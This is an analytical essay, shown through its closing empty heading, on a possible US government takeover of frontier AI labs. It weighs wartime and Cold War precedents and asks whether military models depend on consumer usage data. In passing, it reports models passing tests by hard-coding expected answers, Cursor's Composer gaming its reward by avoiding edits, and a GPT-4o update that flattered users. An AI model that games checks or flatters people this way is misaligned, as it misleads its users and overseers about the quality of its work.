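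According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, patenting in the places and fields that got the most money from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level afterwards, then grew again for decades. Most of the gain went to counties that were already strong in the same technologies. Some of it may have come at the expense of other places, but by 1970 US patenting in the fields OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France.

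Contractors benefited from the war partly because, after it ended, they could use their research in civilian products and their engineers could start companies. The study cannot show what would have happened if the government had remained their only customer.

### How well do the precedents fit AI?

The car, penicillin and rubber programmes are a good guide to running finished models on a large scale. If the military wanted today's models on many more chips, the government would be ordering a known product, which wartime governments have done well. The programmes are a poor guide to developing the next model, because officials can write a detailed specification for a bomber but not for a training method that researchers have not yet found.

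The Manhattan Project sought to invent something new, but it had no consumers to cut off, and no company lost sales when the physics became secret. Consumer AI has a mass public whose payments help fund the research. A takeover would attempt to stop a mass consumer service while keeping its makers inventing at the same pace, and none of the wartime cases combines the two.

AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that private companies hold the knowledge. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in the column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), calls the bomb an ideal example of state industrial policy, but argues that AI grew out of the private businesses behind search engines and online advertising. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, likewise notes that the main developers, the intellectual property and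 the investment are all private. Groves assembled a programme that no company was running, whereas a president today would have to take over working companies without driving away the staff they depend on.

The political setting also differs. The Trump administration compares its Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science, with the Manhattan Project. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the wartime project produced a government-owned bomb for a war Congress had declared. Genesis is a peacetime platform shared with private partners. Many Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and a government would need a similarly serious threat to ask for the same effort now.

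*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. These comparisons have become common in government. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and the energy secretary has spoken of "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons points out that the two technologies cause harm differently. A president alone can order a nuclear strike, which does its damage within the hour, whereas the head of a lab decides to release a model and the harm comes later, when some of its many users misuse it.

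She accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. By that reasoning, a takeover could make matters worse, because it would move them from several chief executives to a single president. She herself concludes that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

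Critics and defenders also disagree about how much of AI a state would need to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would eventually run a secret project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that most military technologies never required such a project. If AI is a component of thousands of products, the state can protect the secret products without controlling AI itself. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page answers that AI does have a choke point, because a rival who stole the weights and the training methods would have most of what it needed. This is a good argument for guarding the labs closely, but it does not show that the government must own them or stop them from serving the public.

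The best defence of the Manhattan Project analogy is that a state can pay for research that has no customers, as no company would have paid for the bomb. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* concedes that the comparison is imperfect, but proposes that the government build models far more powerful than private firms can afford, so that researchers can study their dangers years before such models reach the market.

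That argument has weakened somewhat as private spending has grown, because a programme that only matched the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would now be smaller than the private effort it was meant to outdo. It would become much stronger if a crash led investors to stop paying for larger models, because the government might then be the only buyer left, as it was for plutonium in 1942.

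## What did Cold War military control do to new technologies?

During the Cold War, the US government bought, funded or restricted new technologies for decades, whereas wartime control had lasted only a few years. The armed forces often paid for the first working products, when hardly anyone else would. Where civilians could legally buy the technology, their purchases then funded most of its growth and led to much of the fall in its price. The Soviet Union built computers for its armed forces and ministries but very few for the public, and it fell far behind, though historians disagree about why.

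### Nuclear energy

Nuclear energy came closest to full nationalisation. In 1946 Congress moved the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. EBSCO notes that the government also owned every reactor and nuclear production plant.

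Information is normally secret only if an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power was secret from the start, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a strict reading of the act, a private engineer who thought of a better power reactor could break the law by discussing it.

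By the early 1950s, critics complained that the law held back private firms, overemphasised military work and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Secrecy had not preserved the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and *Atomic Energy Acts* argues that the United States then needed allies more than extreme secrecy. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence, which made commercial nuclear power possible, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Companies could not own the fuel until 1964.

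The monopoly had produced good military reactors. The submarine Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957, used a reactor from the Navy's programme. By then the Soviet Union and Britain were supplying nuclear electricity to their grids. Their programmes were also state monopolies, so state ownership alone does not explain why the United States was slower. Opening the industry to private firms did not immediately create a market. American electricity companies wanted subsidies and a legal limit on what they would owe after an accident, and Congress passed that limit in 1957.

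### The first buyers of integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. In the 1950s the US armed forces badly wanted smaller electronics, but they funded the wrong approaches. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes a Navy project that was obsolete by the time it ended and an Army project that cost $26 million. The Air Force had its own plan, molecular electronics. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without government money, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon saw how to mass-produce it.

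The government mattered much more as a customer. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic gives the figures for the next few years, of which those up to 1964 are partly estimates:

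| Year | Total US shipments of integrated circuits | Bought by the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

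These purchases include NASA's, so the military share was smaller. By 1968 the government was buying nearly 30 times as much, but its share had fallen because sales to other buyers had grown from almost nothing to $197 million.

Early government orders helped chip manufacturers learn. Many of the chips on each silicon wafer are faulty, and the proportion falls as a factory gains experience. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum. In February 1962 the laboratory designing the computer paid $43.50 each for its first hundred, and two months later $29.10 each for the next batch, EEJournal reports. The military also made advance payments, gave detailed feedback and often wanted a second supplier for each chip, which spread know-how between companies.

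Slomovic concludes that there is no clear answer to whether the industry would have developed without this help, because new uses and new abilities were so closely linked, each leading to more of the other. She considers the view that the industry would have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later, since telephone exchanges and large computers needed better components.

### How commercial chips overtook military ones

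Military and aerospace buyers' share of US semiconductor sales fell from 50% in 1960 to about 10% by 1979. The share going into consumer products such as calculators and watches rose from 5% in 1960 to 24% in 1974. Chipmakers began to avoid military work because commercial customers bought far more chips and had less demanding requirements. The armed forces wanted chips that could survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and wanted suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service.

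The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which ran from 1980 to 1990. It was the government's largest chip research effort of the decade, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. All six companies in its main first phase delivered working systems, and Slomovic says the chips met their performance goals.

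Getting the chips into weapons was harder. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them, because managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk using an expensive and unfamiliar part. GAO (1985), the congressional auditor, had already found significant delays and rising costs. In its final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office said the technology had steadily entered both military systems and commercial industry. The office was judging its own work, but it was writing two years after Slomovic, and adoption may have improved by then.

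Secrecy helped keep some of the best companies out. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted commercial use of the chips and the methods for making them. Partly for that reason, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to take part. Intel used its own money to develop a commercial processor with more than a million transistors, which it released in 1989. IBM joined, but it combined the military technology with its own trade secrets, which the Pentagon could not force it to share with the other contractors.

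Chip companies had long worried about this. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, invented the transistor in 1947 and told the military only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared officials would classify it. An AI lab under state direction could not stay out as Intel did, but its staff might share as little as possible, as IBM did.

### Soviet computers and the missing customers

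The Soviet Union started well in computing. In 1950 the government had two teams compete to build a large computer for military calculations. It put seven copies of the winning machine to military use, and an improved version of the losing design became the fastest computer in Europe, according to historian Slava Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015).

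The Soviet computer industry then failed to grow as the American one did. A secret CIA study, the Office of Economic Research's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), estimated that the Soviet Union made about 1,300 computers in 1972, while the United States made more than 20,000. About 8,500 were in use in the Soviet Union and more than 100,000 in the United States. A common Soviet model ran for an average of about 20 hours before breaking down, while American data-processing machines could run for several hundred. Users of the Soviet model also had to write much of their own software, which rarely worked on anyone else's computer.

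To catch up, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's 360 series. They expected to save time and use IBM's large library of programs. But by 1973 the project, called Ryad, was at least three years late. Soviet sources said 300,000 people were working on it in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the whole US computer industry employed about 172,000. The CIA blamed poor components, outdated production methods and weak coordination.

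The gap between American and Soviet computing widened as computers reached American homes and offices. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) reports that the United States had about 38.4 million computers at the end of 1987, while Soviet officials planned to make tens of thousands a year. It cites 1985 estimates that put Soviet computing 10 to 15 years behind.

In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) attributes much of this to Western export controls and to a decision, which she dates to 1967, to import and copy foreign computers. She argues that copying drew money and talent away from original Soviet work and left the country dependent on its rivals' progress. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister who had helped to start the programme, later said that there had been two possible paths and "we chose the wrong one".

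V. K. Levin, an engineer who led the preliminary design, defends the decision to copy IBM in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He says that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to develop comparable system software, and that IBM's manuals were easy to get. He also points out that the European companies whose machines the planners had considered later fell further behind IBM. Levin has a reason to defend his own project, but the CIA also thought copying IBM was a sound idea, though it criticised how the Soviet Union carried it out.

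Gerovitch blames the Soviet bureaucracy, in which each ministry built its own incompatible information system because none wanted to give up information or power. Computers then added to the paperwork without changing how anyone managed the economy.

Copying probably did not start the Soviet lag in computing, though it may have made it harder to catch up. In 1972 every Soviet computer in mass production was still of an older type, so the country had fallen far behind in the number of computers before the copies existed. Weak demand is part of a better explanation. Levin recalls that few organisations could name a task for which they urgently needed a computer, whereas American manufacturers had thousands of businesses to sell to.

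The Soviet and American economies differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of having no consumer market. American households did not own computers in 1972 either, and the buyers the Soviet Union lacked at that stage were private businesses. This suggests that state direction of AI, which keeps some business customers, might do less damage than full nationalisation.

### Cryptography

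Cryptography, the use of codes to keep messages private, was largely a government field until the 1970s. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. The method lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line, which is essential for online shopping and banking. Researchers at Stanford and MIT published their own versions in 1976 and 1977, and companies built products on the published work.

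The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to slow cryptography research. The patent office placed secrecy orders on a device by the computer scientist George Davida and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). NSA specialists had doubts about the scrambler order. One official thought similar technology was already so widely available that secrecy was "too late", according to an NSA history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

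Export law was another obstacle. An NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break the law, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. On legal advice, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman read out his students' papers while the students stood silently beside him, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The NSA and researchers later agreed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Researchers had submitted 25 by 1982 without trouble, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*.

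In the 1990s the rules generally let American companies export only encryption products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using spare computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long. Foreign companies could sell the stronger products that American companies couldn't. Strong encryption had also spread abroad through PGP, a program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him.

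The government relaxed the export rules in 1996 and again in 2000. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The restrictions had delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, and they still left many websites vulnerable in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick the sites into using the old export-strength keys.

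AI methods can spread in the same way once researchers publish them. But unlike PGP, frontier models do not run on an ordinary home computer, so a government could restrict their use more easily than it could restrict encryption.

### Satellites

Export controls on commercial satellites show how hard it is to measure the harm a restriction does. After two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in the mid-1990s, the US government accused the satellite makers of giving China information that could improve its missiles. In 1998 Congress put all commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, which no other space-faring country did.

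Critics blamed the rules for a collapse in the American share of satellite manufacturing, but their figures disagree:

- The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports a fall from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50%.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports a fall of 30 percentage points to 45% in 2000 alone.
- Breaking Defense gives about 70% falling to less than 30% by 2008.

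The sources probably count different kinds of satellite and record sales at different times. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, cites a government study that found the US share fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. He finds that it reached 69% in 2013, while the weapons rules still applied. He also notes that the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites in the early figures were therefore ordered before the rules changed. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s also hit American companies hard.

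Hoffner's longer view makes it unlikely that the rules permanently ruined the industry, but some companies did lose business because of them. The satellite operators Arabsat and Telesat Canada ordered from the European manufacturer Astrium partly to avoid American licensing. In a survey Hoffner cites, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of their foreign sales but only 1% of US space revenue.

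*Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that the law put US manufacturers at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security", because other countries sold equivalent satellites. The government relaxed the rules in 2014, except for sales to China and other embargoed countries.

### GPS

The Global Positioning System is a better precedent for priority access. The US military built the satellites and kept the most accurate signal for itself. It deliberately degraded the public signal, so a civilian receiver could be off by up to about 100 metres. But the armed forces came to rely on civilian receivers too, and during the Gulf War of 1991 the military turned the degradation off because many of its troops were carrying them.

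In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced that the US government would stop making GPS less accurate for civilians, and said their positions would become up to ten times more accurate. According to the government page *Selective Availability*, the government decided in 2007 to build its next satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, which removed a source of doubt for civilian users.

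RTI International made a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate in 2019 that GPS had produced $1.4 trillion of benefits in ten American industries since the 1980s, about 90% of them after 2010. RTI links the recent growth to cheap, small devices and good wireless networks, so the degraded signal probably cost users a small part of that total. The military still pays for the satellites, but phone makers and their customers paid for the devices that made GPS part of everyday life.

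### What carries over to AI

Military money helped most when a new product had few other buyers. Frontier AI already had many other buyers before anyone proposed a takeover, so it is more like chips in the late 1970s, which had a large commercial market, than chips in 1962.

AI resembles chips in two ways that make a mass market valuable. First, the cost of developing a model is largely fixed, so a $1 billion model costs $1,000 per user with a million users but $10 per user with 100 million. Second, AI is useful for almost everything, so an army and a bank can share the cost of the same model. Nuclear weapons have no civilian customers to share their cost. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear field compares with releasing a general and improvable capability to the public.

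But chips became cheaper partly because factories learned from making millions of them, and labs learn nothing from copying a model's files. AI becomes cheaper through research and better hardware, so a military programme with enough money and good researchers could keep some of that progress without selling anything to the public.

AI also differs from GPS in that halting consumer use would free compute for the military. Cutting off civilian GPS users would free almost nothing, because the satellites can serve any number of receivers at once.

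A military programme can also make great progress without a mass market. Nuclear submarines, spy satellites and stealth aircraft all advanced this way. They were specialised and expensive, and the armed forces knew what they wanted and kept paying for decades. The same approach might work for a narrow set of military AI tools, but it would be riskier for general models, whose most valuable uses are hard to predict.

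No government in these cases closed an existing mass market. When military chips fell behind, the Pentagon could still buy from the commercial industry. Priority access would keep that option open for AI, but full nationalisation would leave no American commercial lab to buy from if the government's own models fell behind.

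## Do military AI models need data from consumer use?

Military AI models don't need consumer data for most of what armed forces want them to do. A frontier model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons, and much of its skill at coding and mathematics from tasks that a computer can grade. Records of consumer use help mainly where only a person can judge the result, such as whether an answer was clear or what a vague request meant. If a government stopped consumer service, a lab's models would probably become harder to work with before they became less capable. For intelligence and weapons, the bigger obstacle is that labs have not been able to train on much of the military's own data, because it is secret.

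### What goes into a frontier model

Usage data means records of what users ask, accept, reject and correct. Labs use it mostly in post-training, alongside several other kinds of data.

| Data | Stage | Source | Would a halt to consumer AI cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and licensed text, code and images | Pre-training | Websites, code libraries, books, deals with publishers | No |
| Experts' work | Post-training | Paid programmers, doctors, lawyers and others who write good answers or set hard problems | No |
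| Preference ratings | Post-training | Paid raters who compare two answers, and some users | Partly |
| Synthetic data | Both | Other models, which write examples, rephrase text and grade answers | No |
| Checkable tasks | Post-training | Mathematical problems, software with tests, simulated computers | No |
| Usage data | Post-training | People using the lab's products | Yes, except from businesses and government |

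Labs rarely publish how much of their training data comes from customers and how much from paid contractors. An early exception was OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, and many of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's earlier models. The last stage of training used about 31,000 customer prompts. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI needed only tens of thousands of real requests, and it relied on paid contractors to judge the answers.

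### How a model learns from its users

The programming tool Cursor offers an unusually clear example. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the model on these choices in 2025:

1. Cursor sends the current model to its users.
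2. The model suggests an edit or shows nothing.
3. The software records whether the programmer accepted the suggestion.
4. The software converts that record into a number, called a reward.
5. A training program adjusts the weights so that choices with high rewards become more likely.
6. Cursor releases the updated model and repeats the process.

In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The expected reward is therefore 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Over many rounds, the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

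To adjust the weights, the program works out which small changes would have made each choice more likely, and multiplies them by the reward. It estimates the average of *r* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), where *s* is the user's code, *a* is the model's choice, π is the probability the model gave that choice, and *r* is the reward. This estimate is reliable only if the choices came from the same model the program is adjusting. Cursor therefore needs fresh records after every update, and in 2025 releasing a version and collecting those records took 1.5 to 2 hours. A lab that lost its users could still study their old requests or use them as test questions, but it could not continue this kind of training.

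The records are also crude. In a similar experiment, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still considering it.

### How a model learns from tasks a program can check

Suppose a piece of software counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong. A lab gives the model the faulty code and keeps a set of tests that a correct version would pass. Training might then go like this:

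1. The model makes ten separate attempts at a repair.
2. The tests run on each attempt, and three pass.
3. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the average is 0.3.
4. The training program subtracts the average from each score, which gives the three successful attempts 0.7 and the seven failures −0.3.
5. The program adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

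This works without anyone using the product, and the lab can repeat it with millions of tasks. But the tasks must be the right difficulty, because if all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

The method works poorly where no program can check whether an answer is good. Tests can show that a date calculation is right, but not that a briefing gives a general the right amount of detail. Models can also pass a test without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises the test's dates and returns the expected answers.

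### How much does live use improve a model?

jhallard makes the strongest case for dependence on users. People move to the products with the best models, and their use shows the lab what they prefer, where the model fails and which unusual requests it had not prepared for. The lab uses those records in post-training, which improves the next model and attracts more users. jhallard calls this a flywheel, and in a fictional takeover scenario it runs backwards as customers leave. A government that stopped consumer service would cause much of that loss in a day.

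Cursor's results partly support the claim. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions.

In 2026 Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are small, and Cursor was measuring its own product. But they came from real work, after Cursor had already trained Composer extensively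 by other means.

According to the same article, data from users is still useful because Composer learned mainly in simulated coding environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving Composer instructions. Live users also make some kinds of cheating easier to notice. For example, Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

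Cursor's users are programmers, many of them at work, so its results are weak evidence of what a lab learns from people asking for recipes or holiday plans. Labs evidently want that data too. OpenAI and Google train on ordinary users' chats unless those users change a setting. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had left most consumer chats out of training, began asking individual customers for permission to use theirs, with the consent switch on by default. Anthropic was willing to annoy customers who care about privacy, which suggests that it valued the data. But asking takes a lab little effort, so the decision does not show that the data was essential.

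### What models achieve without it

Anthropic's history is also evidence that capable models don't depend on data from consumer use. Its models were already among the best at programming when it asked for those chats. It had trained them on paid raters' judgements, synthetic data and tasks with checkable answers, with only limited use of customers' conversations. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues noted that most other AI companies still trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released new models only every few months.

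The Chinese lab DeepSeek provided a more direct test in January 2025 with its model R1-Zero, which it trained almost entirely on tasks with checkable answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Few people outside China had used DeepSeek's chatbot before then, so the lab had no large advantage in usage data.

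R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. To produce the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples, about 200,000 samples of writing and other general tasks, and a round of training on human preferences. DeepSeek later acknowledged that web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It may therefore have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's users, who had posted those answers online.

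Checkable tasks have remained central to training since then. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that simulated environments like Composer's had worked very well for coding models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on business customers' data by default, yet businesses use their models for demanding work. The labs still learn from these customers without training on their documents, because customers complain, share test results and threaten to buy from someone else.

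More user feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this helped weaken the main reward, which had limited flattery. Small live tests had shown little sign of the problem because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

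A flattering model would be dangerous in a headquarters, where it might praise a plan because the commander wrote it. Using feedback from soldiers instead of consumers would not remove this problem, because junior officers may be even more likely than consumers to approve an answer that agrees with their superior.

### What each military use needs

| Use | Data it needs | What consumer use supplies | Possible replacement |
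|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Software with known flaws, records of attacks and defences, realistic networks | A little, mostly from security professionals | Closed practice networks, where a program can check whether an attack worked |
| Coding | Code, tests, programmers' corrections | Useful feedback on real projects | Simulated coding environments, the lab's own staff, military programmers |
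| Intelligence analysis | Secret reports, intercepted messages, knowledge of how reliable each source is | General skill at summarising, translating and answering questions | Classified archives, ratings by analysts |
| Planning | Doctrine, supply records, maps, past plans and their results | General skill at office work and vague requests | War games, exercises, planners' corrections |
| Imagery and targeting | Labelled satellite, drone, radar and infrared images | Ordinary photographs, which look very different | Commercial satellite pictures, military archives, paid labellers |
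| Autonomous vehicles | Sensor recordings, steering and speed data, rare accidents | Almost nothing from chatbots | Simulators, test vehicles, recordings from operations |

Coding and cyber operations would lose the least without consumer data, because programs can check much of the work. The labs also employ many programmers who use their employer's models all day. They are a small and unusual group compared with consumers, but they can report failures in detail, and they work on the kind of software a state programme would need.

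Training data for intelligence analysis is harder to replace because archives often don't contain the right answers. A five-year-old report shows what an analyst believed, but nobody may ever have found out whether the analyst was right. Training a model to imitate such reports would teach it the analysts' mistakes as well as their skill. The agencies could pick out old questions whose answers are now known, but somebody with the right clearance would have to do this.

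Planning depends more on feedback from people, because a simulator can check whether fuel would reach a base in time but is less reliable at predicting how an enemy or an ally would react. Consumer use teaches a model to handle incomplete instructions, which military planners also give. Military staff could teach it this too if enough of them used it for real planning.

Vehicles and weapons have the weakest connection to consumer AI. They often need small models that run on board, because a radio link may fail or an enemy may jam it. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power. A large model could still help engineers write a vehicle's software or create scenarios for its simulator.

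### What the Pentagon learns from its own staff

Military staff already produce a large amount of usage data through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which opened on 9 December 2025. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used it and sent tens of millions of prompts, according to the War Department. By the end of August, the total had reached 1.7 million of the department's three million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September, an official said more than two million had used it in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

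In mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly as many every hour as GenAI.mil received in its first five months.

The portal could still support regular training of the kind Cursor does. If staff sent 50 million prompts in those five months, and each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, they produced 100 billion tokens. That would be enough for 50 updates of two billion tokens each, or one every three days. The estimate is rough, because short questions about office documents may be less useful for training than long programming sessions.

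Most use of the GenAI.mil portal is routine. Its models are approved for sensitive but unclassified information (Impact Level 5), and officials expect staff to use them for travel forms, contracts, supply records and similar work. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. Feedback from the portal could therefore make a model better at military administration, which is most of what the department's staff do, but would reveal little about targeting.

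Some of the feedback may also be poor. One official told Vincent that staff must run a finished product through AI at least once before they bring it in. Orders like that produce more records, but people who use a tool only because they have to may not bother to correct it. Another official complained that many staff cannot build agents. If so, the records may also contain little about how agents fail. But the War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents by May, so access may vary between offices.

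Under current rules, little of this feedback reaches the labs' main models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that the portal's data will stay in the government's environment and will not train the company's public or commercial models. That wording would allow the data to train a separate military model, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports more broadly that the military version of ChatGPT will not use the data to train its models. A government that directed the labs could change the rule, and would have a strong reason to if it had cut off their other users.

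The military also benefits indirectly from consumer use. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the models on GenAI.mil as modified versions of the public ones. The changes vary by company. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that in February OpenAI was offering the public version of ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. In each case, the military starts with a product that consumers have already tested. After a halt, it could keep the current versions, but later models would reach soldiers without consumer testing.

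Preparing a military version also takes time. OpenAI and the Pentagon began work on theirs in February and released it at the end of August, nearly two months later than an OpenAI official had expected. A former defence official told Nextgov the preparation was "arduous". It includes finding computing capacity, keeping track of users' security conditions and predicting what they will ask. One Pentagon agency builds the protected environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

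### Training on classified data

Frontier models already process classified documents. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing also letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. A defence official expected this training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

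A model can read a secret report without its weights changing, and software can first check whether the user is cleared to see it. But if the model is trained on the report, information from it enters the weights, where no such check is possible, and the model might later repeat it to someone without the right clearance. The agencies might therefore need separate versions for different groups of staff, each trained on less data.

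Under the plan, a copy of the commercial model would be trained in a data centre approved for secret work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with a security clearance would see it only in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that the Pentagon intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite pictures. Earlier contracts of this kind had covered only older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy.

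Engineers with security clearances may be able to learn a good deal without a large archive. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses such as intelligence, logistics and combat. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of records and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Engineers who sit with intelligence analysts can see which answers the analysts reject and why, which may be more useful than thousands of consumer ratings.

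Getting enough suitable data would still take time. According to an October memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), outdated classification procedures have caused "dysfunction" in the department. If officials have marked old documents inconsistently, somebody must sort them before a lab can safely use them. The Pentagon's AI office now supports a War Data Platform as well as Maven, its main system for intelligence and targeting (Soldier Systems, 2026). A common platform might make the sorting easier.

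Secret training also needs chips in secure buildings. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an especially acute shortage at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house the latest chips. The government could get the chips by taking over the labs' data centres, but it would still have to secure the sites. Stopping consumer service would speed up that work only by making some buildings available.

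### Which losses would matter first?

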